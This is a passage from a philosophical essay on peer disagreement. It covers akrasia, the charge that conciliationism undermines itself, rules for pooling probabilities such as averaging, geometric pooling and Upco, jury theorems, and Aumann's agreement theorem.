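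It fails in a case that Timothy Williamson devised. Chloe is looking at a clock with no markings and only a minute hand, which jumps from one minute to the next. The hand is at 20 minutes past, but she cannot see it precisely. She should think 20 most likely but give some credence to 19 and 21. Suppose the rational credences are 0.6 in the true position and 0.2 in each of its neighbours, and that Chloe knows this.

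Chloe's credence in 20 should then be 0.6. But she knows that if the hand is at 19 or 21, the rational credence in 20 is only 0.2. Her average estimate of the rational credence in 20 is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2, which is 0.44. Rational Reflection requires her credence to match this estimate, but 0.6 is higher. So although 0.6 is the credence she should have, she can see that it may be too high and cannot be too low.

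Elga traces the problem to the fact that learning which credences are rational would tell Chloe something about the clock. A credence of 0.6 in 20 is rational only if the hand is at 20. If she learned that this was the rational credence, she should become certain that the hand was at 20, but Rational Reflection would keep her at 0.6. Elga's revised principle is:

Cr(A, given that Pr is ideal) = Pr(A, given that Pr is ideal)

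Here Pr stands for a complete set of credences. Chloe should defer to the credences that the ideal set would assign if it also included the information that it was ideal. The set that assigns 0.6 to 20 would then assign it 1, which is the right answer. This is like deferring to an expert after telling the expert something that only you know.

Elga's principle allows Chloe to be akratic. Ye works through an example of Horowitz's that makes the akrasia more striking. A dart lands at a point on a grid. You can see only roughly where it landed, which leaves five equally likely points, the actual one and the four next to it. You should be 80% confident that the dart is at one of the four outer points. But if it is, the points you can't rule out are a different five, which include only one of the original outer four. Your evidence then supports only 20% confidence that the dart is at one of those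 four. So you should be 80% confident that it is at one of them, and also 80% confident that your evidence supports only 20% confidence in that claim.

Horowitz thinks akrasia is rational here because you can predict that the evidence will point away from the truth about this particular claim. Aisha cannot predict that her evidence will mislead her in this way. Gauge readings that support "enough fuel" are a good sign that there is enough, so if she doubts that hers support it, she should doubt that she has enough. This seems the right way to separate the two cases, although Weatherson, and separately Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio, have argued that akrasia can be rational more often than Horowitz allows. Other philosophers, including Smithies, reject the examples because they think it is never rational to be uncertain about what your evidence is or what it supports.

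Worsnip argues in *Evidence-Coherence Conflicts Revisited* that following the evidence and having coherent beliefs are separate requirements, which can conflict. In one example, Miss Marple, an excellent detective, and her great-niece Mabel search a house for clues to a murder. The clues do not point to anyone, but Miss Marple makes a rare mistake and tells Mabel that they support the vicar's guilt. Her statement is strong evidence about what the clues support and somewhat weaker evidence about the vicar, since even good evidence can point to an innocent person. It could therefore be strong enough for Mabel to believe that her evidence supports the vicar's guilt, but not that he is guilty. In *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia*, Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio count this combination as akrasia too, if Mabel thinks that rationality forbids her to withhold belief in his guilt.

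Worsnip used to think that nothing could settle such conflicts, but now argues that coherence takes priority when they result from misleading higher-order evidence. This supports philosophers who want Aisha to avoid akrasia. But as Agolli points out, a ban on akrasia does not determine which of the two conflicting attitudes she should give up. She could satisfy it by losing confidence in her fuel or by dismissing the warning.

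Her reliability does settle the matter. Christensen has argued that we should aim for beliefs we expect to be accurate, and should not defer even slightly to every theory of rationality that might be true, such as the theory that it is rational to believe whatever makes you happy. Learning that this theory implied she should be confident about the fuel would give Aisha no reason to fly on. But she has a very good reason to turn back if she learns that half the pilots in her position get the answer wrong.

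## Does conciliationism undermine itself?

In 2009, Christensen judged that philosophers were about evenly split over conciliationism. Kelly, Titelbaum, Wedgwood and others who reject it know the arguments for it as well as its defenders do. If a peer's disagreement should make you less confident, it seems that conciliationists should become less confident in conciliationism. Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, states the objection as a short argument:

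1. If people recognise each other as peers and disagree about a claim, they should suspend judgement about it.
2. People who recognise each other as peers disagree about conciliationism.
3. So they should suspend judgement about conciliationism.

Conciliationists would gain little by denying the second premise on the ground that, as King argues, true peers are rare. A principle that applied only to true peers would then apply to hardly any real disputes.

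The argument concerns only what conciliationists may believe at present. Critics also charge that conciliationism gives incompatible instructions and that anyone who follows it is caught in a loop.

### Unbelievable, inconsistent or unstable?

A view can be true even if nobody can rationally believe it at present, since evidence is sometimes misleading. Christensen (2013) adds in *Epistemic Modesty Defended* that epistemologists could rationally believe conciliationism if they all came to accept it. For now, its defenders are in an awkward position, which Dixon compares to that of someone who says, "It is raining, but I don't believe it." Christensen joked in an interview with 3:16 that he is probably a bit more confident in conciliationism than it allows.

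The charge of incompatible instructions is more serious. Elga (2010) illustrates it with two magazines in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*. *Consumer Reports* advises readers to buy only toaster X, while *Smart Shopper* advises them to buy only toaster Y. *Consumer Reports* also advises readers to ignore *Consumer Reports* and follow *Smart Shopper*, so nobody can take all of the advice in *Consumer Reports*.

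The equal weight view might lead to the same trouble. Suppose you are a historian with a credence of 0.9 that a wish to intimidate the Soviet Union influenced Truman's decision to drop the bomb. An equally good historian has a credence of 0.1, so on the equal weight view yours should become 0.5. But you know that philosophers you consider your peers reject the equal weight view and think you should stay at 0.9. You split the difference with them too, and your credence in the equal weight view falls from near certainty to 0.5. You now think it equally likely that the rational credence about Truman is 0.5 and that it is 0.9, so a natural compromise is 0.7. The equal weight view directly requires 0.5, but following it has given you a reason to adopt 0.7.

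Christensen points out that the 0.7 depends on both the equal weight view and a principle like Rational Reflection, which ties your credences to your opinions about which credences are rational. Without that principle, you could stay at 0.5 about Truman while doubting the rule that led you there. But conciliationists can't easily give up all such principles. The other historian's disagreement gave you a reason to move towards her credence because it suggested that 0.9 was not the rational one.

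The loop arises when you apply the same kind of averaging to conciliationism itself. Brian Weatherson raised this problem, and Christensen illustrates it with Connie, who has a credence of 0.99 in conciliationism, and Steadman, who is equally confident in a steadfast view. After a long discussion, Connie lowers her credence to about 0.5. But she now thinks there is an even chance that she should have stayed at 0.99, so she moves up to about 0.75. Conciliationism now looks likely again, so she drops to about 0.62, and so on.

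Matt Weiner showed that the series settles down. If Connie and Steadman both begin completely certain, Connie's final credence, c, has to satisfy:

c = c × 0.5 + (1 − c) × 1

The solution is 2/3. (If you have a credence of 2/3 in the equal weight view, the compromise about Truman is about 0.63, which still conflicts with 0.5.)

Christensen still finds the averaging odd, because the more confident Connie is in conciliationism, the more it lowers her confidence. Weintraub, in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, replies that this is harmless. Conciliationism requires people to lose confidence when peers disagree, so someone who trusts it more will naturally concede more in a dispute about it. Weintraub also denies that Connie must keep moving towards Steadman until she agrees with him. She has already taken his opinion into account, and counting it again would be like changing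 her mind because she read the same newspaper twice. The loop is therefore much less of a threat than the incompatible instructions.

### Making an exception

Elga thinks the incompatible instructions refute any view on which you should always move your opinion toward that of a peer who disagrees with you. He proposes a partly conciliatory view instead, on which you should do this for many subjects but not for disagreement itself.

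This exception looks ad hoc. Elga replies by imagining a reader who complains that *Consumer Reports* always rates itself the best consumer magazine. The editors can answer that they offer their advice about toasters as good advice, and that they could not consistently do so while calling a rival's contrary advice better. Elga thinks that every basic method of responding to evidence must likewise treat itself as correct.

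His reply explains why a consistent method can't recommend a rival, but it gives you no reason to think your method is the right one. The editors of *Smart Shopper* could rank their own magazine first for the same reason. Weintraub adds that a magazine can give itself the top rating only if it earns that rating on its usual tests, and that conciliationism seems to fail its own test.

Elga suggests being certain of the partly conciliatory view. Christensen objects that the arguments for it are as difficult and as easy to get wrong as any others in philosophy. If many excellent philosophers reject the view, you could be certain of it only by thinking that you were unusually reliable on this subject or had been lucky, and you have no independent evidence for either. Exempting the view from conciliation makes it consistent, but requires the kind of dogmatism that conciliationists criticise in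 other people.

John Pittard, whose argument Weintraub sets out, defends staying resolute in a different way. He thinks that you conciliate in order to defer to your peer, and that you can defer either to her conclusion or to her way of reasoning. When you disagree about tomorrow's weather, lowering your confidence does both. But suppose you disagree about conciliationism with someone who thinks people should never conciliate. If you lower your confidence in conciliationism, you defer to her conclusion but respond in a way she thinks is wrong. If you keep your confidence, you respond as she recommends but don't defer to her conclusion. Pittard concludes that neither response is more deferential, so you may keep your confidence in conciliationism.

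Weintraub answers that keeping your view follows the other person's way of reasoning only once, whereas your confidence in conciliationism affects how you respond to every later disagreement. The argument also works only against some opponents. A right-reasons theorist such as Titelbaum would say that you misjudged the case for conciliationism and should give it up, so if you kept it, you would not be deferring to him in either way.

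### Following a rule you doubt

Another option is to lose confidence in conciliationism but keep following it. Bryan Frances suggests treating it as a rule of thumb that is closer to the truth than its steadfast rivals, without believing that it is true. Christensen replies that steadfast philosophers also deny that it is closer to the truth, so conciliationists would have to lose confidence in that claim too.

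Christensen answered in 2013 that you may, like Aisha, have to violate some ideal of rationality whatever you do. Here the conflict is between respecting evidence that you have made a mistake and keeping your credences in line with your opinions about which credences are rational. Weintraub reports Jason Decker's objection that a right-reasons theorist can use the same defence, by admitting that ignoring a peer violates an ideal but adding that giving way would violate a more important one.

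In *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty*, Christensen argues that following a rule you doubt can be fully rational, which means accepting some epistemic akrasia. He imagines a student, Dara, whose professors all teach that past experience can lead to accurate beliefs but never to rational ones. Dara trusts them and so thinks it would be irrational to believe that his sandwich will nourish him. But he should still believe it, because he has every reason to think the belief is accurate. Similarly, you might doubt that 0.5 is the rational credence about Truman but keep that credence because the other historian is as likely to be right as you are.

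This works if your opponents think that something other than accuracy, such as intellectual independence, makes it rational to keep your original credence. But Weintraub points out that conciliationists also disagree with one another about how far to change it. Suppose a peer thinks that the other historian's opinion deserves a weight of only 0.2, and so your credence should be 0.74. Your peer cares about accuracy as much as you do, so if you take this view seriously, you have to doubt both that 0.5 is the rational credence and that it is the accurate one. In the abstract of a talk at UMass, Christensen grants that accuracy can't justify akrasia in general but says that no such justification is needed.

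Weintraub and Matheson avoid akrasia by settling the dispute about the rule first. Just as you should check your car's brakes before driving if you suspect they are faulty, you should decide how much to trust the equal weight view before responding to the other historian. You would then have a single credence about Truman, roughly 0.63. But the equal weight view requires a different credence. If 0.63 is rational for you, the view needs an exception for people who have good reason to doubt it.

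### Commitment without belief

Will Fleisher proposes that conciliationists should endorse their view without believing it. Endorsing a theory, in his sense, means developing it and defending it against objections, as scientists often do with theories they think are probably false. Research benefits when people pursue different theories, so endorsing a theory can be reasonable even when believing it is not. Zach Barnett makes a related, more general proposal that philosophers can sincerely hold the philosophical views they reach when they set disagreement aside.

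Endorsement would allow conciliationists to keep writing papers about conciliationism. But it wouldn't help the historian choose between 0.5 and 0.7, because that is a choice about what to believe about Truman.

Dixon argues that no reply can succeed by conciliationist standards. Every reply, including Fleisher's, is a philosophical argument, and equally able philosophers will almost certainly reject some step in it. Conciliationists will therefore have to suspend judgement about whether it works. Lara Buchak and Elizabeth Jackson think you can go on believing a controversial theory as long as you lower your credence in it, but Dixon thinks this is really a steadfast view. Surveys have found philosophers fairly evenly divided on many questions, so Dixon sees little prospect of a consensus.

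Dixon then argues that you should believe a theory is false if you are not justified in believing it and have good reason to think you almost certainly never will be. Dixon concludes that there is no hope for conciliationism and that everyone should reject it.

The argument about replies is persuasive, and it means conciliationists can't be confident in any defence of their view. But it is a mistake to conclude that they should disbelieve conciliationism, because a permanent stalemate is a reason to suspend judgement. If the dispute never ends, then by conciliationist standards nobody will ever be justified in denying conciliationism either. Dixon's principle would then require you to disbelieve the denial too, and you can't consistently disbelieve both a view and its denial.

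### When a peer denies being your peer

Mulligan (2015) argues in *Disagreement, peerhood, and three paradoxes of conciliationism* that similar contradictions arise when people disagree about who counts as a peer. In one of his cases, Tom thinks Jimmy is his intellectual equal, but Jimmy says he isn't and that Tom should ignore his opinions. If Tom's credence that they are peers is 0.9 and Jimmy's is 0.1, Tom should move to 0.5. He then no longer believes that Jimmy is his peer, which was his reason for listening to Jimmy.

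Gausselin, in *Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem*, extends the case. Tom and Jimmy have spent the summer studying a philosophical thesis. Suppose Tom's credence in it is 0.1 and Jimmy's is 0.9, so Tom moves to 0.5. The next day, Jimmy says that he is not Tom's equal. Gausselin thinks conciliationism now has incompatible implications for what Tom should do. He should stay at 0.5, because Jimmy is in fact his peer and he has good evidence of this. But he should also go back to 0.1, because he no longer believes Jimmy is his peer.

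According to Gausselin, the usual replies do not help here. Elga's exception covers basic methods of reasoning, but whether Jimmy is as good a philosopher as Tom is an ordinary factual question, and it would be absurd to refuse to change your mind about such questions. People often disagree about somebody's standing, as some experts on AI risk do, and a peer's opinion about it is worth having. Settling the rule first does not help either, because Tom and Jimmy agree on the rule and disagree only about whether it applies to them. Tom also cannot stay at 0.5 on the ground that it is accurate, because he now doubts that Jimmy's opinion is a good guide to the truth.

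Aleks Knoks replies to Mulligan that the puzzle is not peculiar to conciliationism, since it arises whenever someone tells you something that implies they are unreliable. Gausselin's version also seems less serious if Tom can give Jimmy's opinion some weight without treating him as a full peer. Suppose Tom thinks there is an even chance that Jimmy is his peer, and would otherwise give Jimmy's opinion no weight. He can average 0.5 and 0.1 and adopt a credence of 0.3. Elga's rule for weighting advisers already allows this. The case is harder if Jimmy says that he is a poor judge of people's abilities, including his own, because the more Tom believes this, the less reason he has to trust Jimmy's word on it.

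### Which views are safe?

The self-undermining objection applies to any view on which disagreement can lower your confidence, provided that people can disagree about the view itself. It therefore also applies to Kelly's total evidence view, Lackey's justificationist view, and a much weaker principle that Christensen calls Minimal Humility. Suppose you think about a complicated question for ten minutes and reach an answer, then learn that many people, most of them cleverer than you, have thought about it at length and have independently and unanimously rejected your answer. Minimal Humility requires only that you become less confident in your answer. But if your answer was that Minimal Humility is true, the principle requires you to become less confident in the principle itself. Rules about lowering your confidence when drugs or hypoxia may have impaired your thinking face the same difficulty,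 since a pilot could be short of oxygen while she is working out whether to accept them.

Weintraub finds only two views that are completely safe from undermining themselves. One, which perhaps nobody holds, is that you should never change your mind because of disagreement, however many people reject your opinion. The other is the right-reasons view, which allows anyone who has correctly judged the arguments for it to remain confident in it. But it also allows Greg to keep his opinion when a thousand mathematicians disagree with him.

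It is hard to believe that an argument against Minimal Humility could be sound, but, as Weintraub says, pointing out that other views face the same objection does not show where the argument goes wrong. The most doubtful step is the assumption that your credences must always reflect your opinions about which credences are rational. If that principle has exceptions, the equal weight view may give the historian only one instruction, to adopt 0.5. If it has none, the equal weight view is false as a universal rule. Even then, a historian who settled the dispute about the rule first would move from 0.9 to about 0.63, two thirds of the change the equal weight view requires.

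## How should the opinions of several people be combined?

When two historians with credences of 0.9 and 0.1 give each other's opinions equal weight, both move to 0.5. Averaging the two credences is the simplest way to get this figure, but other rules also treat the opinions equally and give 0.5. The rules give different answers when the credences don't add up to 1, for example when yours is 0.7 and a friend's is 0.9.

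Statisticians call rules for combining people's opinions pooling rules. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviewed the work on them two decades before most of the philosophical debate about peers. People often use pooling to produce a single opinion for a group, such as a panel of climate experts advising a government, whose members may keep their own views. But a conciliationist can use the same rules to work out what each person should believe.

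### Three ways to pool 0.7 and 0.9

Linear pooling takes an average. If n people have credences p1 to pn, and their weights w1 to wn add up to 1, the pooled credence is:

P = w1 × p1 + w2 × p2 + … + wn × pn

Peers get equal weights, so 0.7 and 0.9 become 0.80.

Geometric pooling averages the odds by multiplying them and taking a root. A credence of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33 to 1, and a credence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. For a yes-or-no claim on which n peers have odds O1 to On, the pooled odds are:

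O = (O1 × O2 × … × On)^(1/n)

Here 2.33 × 9 is 21, and the square root of 21 is about 4.58. Odds of 4.58 to 1 correspond to a credence of about 0.82.

Multiplicative pooling leaves out the root. The odds become 21 to 1, a credence of about 0.95. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend this rule under the name Upco. For two people with credences p and q, it is:

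P_new = p × q / [p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)]

If the credences are 0.9 and 0.1, the odds are 9 and 1/9, and all three rules give 0.5. Easwaran and colleagues suspect that philosophers came to equate equal weight with averaging because they mostly discussed symmetrical cases like this one.

When there are more than two possibilities, as in a three-horse race, the geometric and multiplicative rules combine the probabilities of each possibility in the same way and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

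### When the answer should be higher than both credences

Your evidence and your friend's can together support a confidence of 0.95 even though neither of you was that confident. Suppose the claim began at even odds and you then looked at different evidence. Yours raised the odds to 7 to 3, multiplying them by about 2.33, and your friend's multiplied them by 9. Both sets of evidence together give odds of 21 to 1, or about 0.95. Your friend's 0.9 was too low given all the evidence because it left out what you had found. Averaging would make your friend less confident on learning that you had also found evidence for the claim.

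Suppose you and your friend have a coin of unknown bias, and you both begin by treating every possible bias as equally likely. You toss the coin four times and see three heads, and your friend tosses it six times and sees five. If you multiply your probability for each possible bias by your friend's and rescale the results, you get exactly the opinion of someone who saw all ten tosses. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) credits Franz Dietrich with the general result that, for opinions about objective chances, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to yours.

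The argument depends on both of you starting at even odds. Suppose instead that you are both wondering whether Saturday will be sunny in Southern California, where 80% of days are. You both started at odds of 4 to 1, so multiplying your present odds counts the starting odds twice. To correct for this, you divide by the starting odds once for each person after the first, which gives odds of 21/4, or a credence of 0.84. If you had both started at a credence of 0.9, the answer would be 0.7, because your friend's credence would not have changed and only you would have learned anything.

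How opinions should be combined also depends on whether people have separate evidence. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, consider multiplicative pooling suitable when people's information is private, apart from some common background, and geometric pooling suitable when they all have the same information. If everyone on a panel reaches 0.9 from the same data, the panel has no further data to justify a higher probability.

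This seems to favour geometric pooling for peers, since many definitions require them to share their evidence. But people with the same evidence can still make separate mistakes. If two diners independently work out that each share is $43, both should become more confident, even though they looked at the same bill. Christensen thinks that a doctor who is 97% confident in a dosage should become more confident when an equally qualified colleague independently reaches 96%. Multiplicative pooling would raise the doctor's confidence to about 99.9%.

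Easwaran and colleagues suggest a compromise for less conclusive evidence. Suppose two forecasters are sure that their shared data make rain either 60% or 40% likely, and each is 75% confident that the figure is 60%, so each has a credence of 0.55 in rain. When they learn that they agree, they should apply Upco to their opinions about what the data support. This makes them 90% confident in the higher figure and raises their credence in rain to 0.58. Their credence could never rise above 0.6, however many forecasters agreed, because the data don't support more than that.

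### What each rule preserves

One way to choose between the rules is to list properties that a good rule should have and check which rules have them.

| | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled credence from 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Keeps a credence that everyone shares | Yes | Yes | Not usually |
| Same result whether everyone gets new evidence before or after pooling | No | Yes | No |
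| Same result whether one person gets new evidence before pooling or the group gets it afterwards | No | No | Yes |
| Keeps two coin tosses independent | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose your credence in rain is 0.7 and your friend's is 0.9, and you both hear a forecast that is nine times as likely before a dry day as before a wet one. The forecast divides your odds by nine and lowers your credences to about 0.21 and 0.5. Averaging these gives 0.35, but averaging your original credences and then updating on the forecast gives 0.31. Someone who controlled when the forecast came out could therefore influence your conclusion. Geometric pooling gives 0.34 in either order.

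Multiplicative pooling does worst here. It gives 0.70 if you pool first but 0.21 if you both update first, because it then counts the same forecast twice. But if only you hear the forecast, it gives 0.70 whether you update before pooling or the two of you update together afterwards. Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative rules always give the same result in either order when the evidence is private.

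Averaging can also make events dependent when everyone thinks they are independent. Suppose you think each of two coins has a 1/3 chance of landing heads, your friend thinks each has a 2/3 chance, and you both think the tosses are independent. The average of your probabilities for two heads is 5/18. But averaging gives each coin a 1/2 chance of heads, so if the tosses were still independent, the probability of two heads would be 1/4. If the first coin lands heads, your pooled credence that the second will too rises from 1/2 to 5/9. The other two rules give two heads a probability of 1/4.

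However, Dietrich and List report that no rule of any of these three kinds preserves every judgement of independence unless it adopts one person's opinions. They also doubt that every such judgement is worth preserving, since some are numerical coincidences that reflect no insight into causes. Easwaran and colleagues prove that Upco preserves independence when people agree that the answer to one whole question has no bearing on the answer to another, as with the two coins.

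When there are more than two possibilities, linear rules are the only ones that keep unanimous opinions and make the pooled credence in each claim depend only on people's credences in that claim. A committee's chair therefore can't change its opinion about snow by adding hail to the agenda. But linear rules can also exclude relevant information. Suppose you and a friend both think horses A, B and C are equally likely to have won a race. In another race, you both still give A 1/3, but separate evidence leads each of you to give B almost 2/3 and C almost 0. Your combined evidence should raise the credence in B, and since the credence in C can barely fall, the credence in A has to. A linear rule gives A 1/3 in both races, while Upco lowers it to about 0.2 in the second.

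The result of repeated averaging also depends on the order in which you meet people. If you start at 0.3 and meet peers at 0.5 and then 0.8, splitting the difference each time takes you to 0.6. If you meet them in the opposite order, you end up at 0.525. You can avoid this by remembering everyone's original credence and averaging all the credences at once. Upco also avoids it, giving 0.63 in either order.

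Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of using the available evidence. This is a serious problem for the common version of the equal weight view, on which peers split the difference, because the view is about evidence, not fairness. It doesn't refute the equal weight view itself, which any of the three rules could satisfy. *Opinion Pooling* also surveys imprecise probabilities, which would let a group report a range such as 0.7 to 0.9 instead of a single number.

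### Updating on the fact that someone disagrees

A Bayesian can treat your friend's credence like any other piece of evidence. The question is how much more likely your friend was to report it if the claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(friend reports q, given that the claim is true) / P(friend reports q, given that it is false)

Suppose your credence in a claim is 0.7 and your friend reports a credence of 0.9. If your friend reports 0.9 for 30% of true claims of this kind and 10% of false ones, the report triples your odds from 7:3 to 7:1, which raises your credence to about 0.88. Upco gives the right answer when your friend is nine times as likely to report 0.9 if the claim is true as if it is false.

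Easwaran and colleagues accept the Bayesian method as the standard and offer Upco only as a shortcut, because the full method quickly becomes unmanageable. If you and two peers have opinions about two yes-or-no claims, and your peers round their probabilities to the nearest tenth, you have to consider more than 300,000 combinations of facts and opinions. You also can't know in advance how a stranger's credences relate to the truth. *Support for Geometric Pooling*, by Baccelli and Stewart, identifies conditions under which the full method gives the same result as geometric pooling, but describes them as restrictive. These conditions rely partly on the assumption that everyone starts from the same probabilities, which Aumann's theorem about disagreement also requires.

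The shortcuts are least reliable when someone is almost certain. Mulligan (2026) argues in *The Rational Response to Excessive Confidence* that existing conciliatory rules give the wrong results in such cases and that a Bayesian approach does not. Suppose your credence is 0.1 and a colleague's is 0.9999. Linear pooling gives 0.55, geometric pooling 0.97 and multiplicative pooling (Upco) 0.999. Under the last two rules, a colleague who is sure enough can produce almost any result. If six people are practically certain that a claim is true and five are equally certain that it is false, Upco treats the group like one person who is practically certain that it is true.

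With the Bayesian method, how far you should move depends on how reliably your colleague's certainty indicates that a claim is true. If the colleague is ten times as likely to express such certainty about a true claim as about a false one, you should move from 0.1 to about 0.53. If the colleague is equally likely to express it about true and false claims, you should stay at 0.1. Averaging would take you to 0.55 in both cases.

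However, the Bayesian method cannot correct a mistake in your original opinion, so it does not help the two peers in Kelly's example who both misjudged their evidence. It also doesn't settle the dispute over Independence, which is about whether you may use your own reasoning about the claim when you estimate how reliable your friend is.

### Juries and majorities

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about majority votes. Suppose an odd number of jurors vote on a yes-or-no question, each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their votes are independent given the true answer. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows.

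Suppose three jurors are each right 60% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such jurors, it is right about 98% of the time. But if each juror is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

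Under Upco, if each juror is right 80% of the time, each vote for a verdict multiplies its odds by four and each vote against divides them by four, so only the margin matters. A vote of 1,010 to 1,000 therefore makes the verdict more than 99.9999% likely, just as a unanimous vote of ten does. Easwaran and colleagues say this is correct if the jurors are independent, although many people find it hard to believe. Those people have good reason to doubt it, because if 2,010 independent jurors were each right 80% of the time, about 1,600 of them should have voted the same way. A nearly even split shows that the jurors are less reliable than assumed, or not independent.

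Elga describes an unwelcome consequence that seems to follow from the equal weight view when you have many peers. If you have 99 peers on some question, your own careful thinking seems to get only a hundredth of the total weight, so you might as well take a poll instead of thinking the question through. Elga adds in a note that a full version of the view would have to consider how independently your peers reached their conclusions.

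In some cases, your own opinion should clearly get only a hundredth of the weight. If 99 people with eyesight as good as yours, watching from their own seats, all thought horse B won, you should not keep believing that A did. Your thinking is still useful to other people even when it barely affects your own conclusion, because opinions are only worth polling if people have thought for themselves. The worry about giving your own opinion so little weight is more persuasive when your peers have read the same books or learned from the same teachers, because their opinions may then amount to far fewer than 99 separate judgements.

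### How much is a consensus worth?

In an earlier paper, *The Epistemology of Disagreement: Why Not Bayesianism?*, Mulligan imagines that you are one of three equally successful gamblers who are all 80% confident that the same horse will win. You and the second gambler judge horses by how they look on the morning of the race, while the third uses a mathematical model. The second gambler's agreement gives you almost no new evidence, because you expected someone with your method to reach your conclusion. The third gambler's agreement should make you more confident. Upco would raise your credence to 0.94 in either case.

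Mulligan recommends a formula by Christian Genest and Mark Schervish, which for one other person is:

new credence = your credence + λ × (their credence − the credence you expected them to have)

λ represents how much independent insight the other person has. If you expected the third gambler to say 0.4 and set λ at 0.3, your credence rises from 0.8 to 0.92. The second gambler said what you expected, so your credence stays at 0.8. The formula captures the value of surprise well, but you have to choose λ yourself. Mulligan sets it at 0.5 in the restaurant case, which produces equal weight, and near zero in Lackey's 2 + 2 example, which produces steadfastness. A conciliationist and a steadfast philosopher could therefore use the same formula and disagree about every case.

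For larger groups, statisticians have a simple measure of how many independent opinions a set of dependent ones is worth:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If 100 people's errors have a correlation of 0.1, their opinions carry about as much information as 9 independent ones (100/10.9). Adding more people would help little, since even a million opinions with this correlation carry slightly less information than ten independent ones.

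The formula describes how precise a simple average of numerical estimates is, and it is only a rough guide for votes and credences. It assumes that everyone's errors vary by the same amount and that the errors of every pair of people are equally correlated. It also leaves out any fixed bias that everyone shares. If all the estimates tend to be 10% too high, the average will be too high however many people contribute.

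Even a rough estimate of how independent people's opinions are can make a large difference. Suppose 100 people each have a credence of 0.6 in a claim that began at even odds. If you treat them as independent and multiply their odds, you become practically certain. If you treat them as nine independent people, you get odds of about 38 to 1, or a credence of 0.97. Easwaran and colleagues suggest correcting for dependence by giving dependent peers less weight. If five people's opinions are worth three independent ones, each person counts as three fifths of a person.

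Forecasters can estimate the correction from past results. *Aggregating forecasts* describes a method by Satopää and colleagues that takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds and makes it more extreme by an amount fitted to the data. The method beat the mean, the median and ordinary geometric pooling on real forecasts, even though those forecasts did not meet its statistical assumptions. This suggests that forecasters often have some separate information, which plain averaging does not use. But the method needs past questions with known answers, and many disputes have none.

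Philosophers disagree about which kinds of dependence reduce the value of a consensus. Kelly thinks the number of people who agree matters little if they didn't form their views independently, as when philosophers trained at Oxford or Harvard took their views from their teachers. Jennifer Lackey replies that people can rely on someone without merely echoing them. A student may accept her teacher's view only after checking the arguments, and would have rejected it if she had found a serious mistake.

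The Bayesian formula shows when each of them is right. Suppose a student would accept 95% of her teacher's true claims but only 60% of the false ones. Her agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 95/60, or about 1.6, even if she would never have thought of the claim without the teacher. A disciple who accepts everything the teacher says is equally likely to agree with true and false claims, so his agreement doesn't change the odds.

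Zach Barnett proposes asking whether you could have predicted the agreement. If you were certain in advance that twenty people would all reach the same conclusion, whatever it was, their shared belief is worth only as much as the belief of any one of them. This gives the right answer about the disciple. But unpredictable agreement can be worthless too. If a student tosses a coin to decide whether to believe the teacher, you can't predict whether they will agree, but the student is no more likely to accept a true claim than a false one.

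People can also lose their independence by talking to one another. Suppose your credence is 0.8 and two colleagues with separate evidence each have a credence of 0.6. If you apply Upco to all three opinions, you get 0.90. But if your colleagues first apply Upco to each other's opinions, they both rise to 0.69, and combining your credence with their new ones gives 0.95, because you have counted each colleague's evidence twice. To avoid this, you could give each of their new credences half weight, or ask what they thought before they spoke to each other.

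## What if the two sides share neither assumptions nor standards?

Two ideal reasoners who started from the same assumptions and kept track of where their opinions came from would end up agreeing, however different their private information was. This claim is based on *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976), which proves that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current credences in a claim are common knowledge, then those credences are equal.

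Prior probabilities are the probabilities that Bayesians start with and then update, and the theorem assumes that both people update theirs correctly. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on. If you and a friend tell each other your credences and trust each other, the credences become common knowledge.

### Two people and four cards

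Aumann shows with a small example that knowing each other's credences is not enough. In a card version of the example, a dealer draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is that the card is a 1 or a 4. You find out only whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Your friend finds out only whether it is a 4. Each of you knows what kind of information the other has.

Suppose the card is a 1. Your credence in the claim is 1/2, and your friend's is 1/3, because she has ruled out only the 4. You know her credence, since you know the card isn't a 4. She knows yours, since it would be 1/2 whether the number was low or high. But your credences are not common knowledge. For all she knows, the card is a 3, in which case you would think that it might be a 4 and that she might be certain of the claim.

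Now she says "one third" aloud, so you both know that the card is not a 4. You stay at 1/2, but if the card had been a 3, you would have dropped to 0. So when you answer "one half", she can rule out the 3 and move to 1/2 too. You now agree, although neither of you has said what you found out.

The proof relies on the fact that your credence before learning something is a weighted average of the credences you might have after learning it. If your credence is common knowledge, it would be the same in every possibility consistent with what is common knowledge. So if it would be 1/2 whatever you had privately learned, it must also be 1/2 if you had learned none of it. The same is true of your friend. Without private information, the two of you would know the same things and, given the same priors, have the same credence. Your actual credences must therefore be equal too.

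If two people keep disagreeing, at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail. They may have different priors. Their opinions may not be common knowledge, because they have not finished talking or do not trust each other. Or one of them may have updated badly. Aumann notes that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias.

Lack of time seems the most innocent of these explanations, and Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, originally expected it to be a good one. The results went the other way. For two people with the same priors to come within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to exchange a number of short messages of the order of:

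1 / (δ × ε²)

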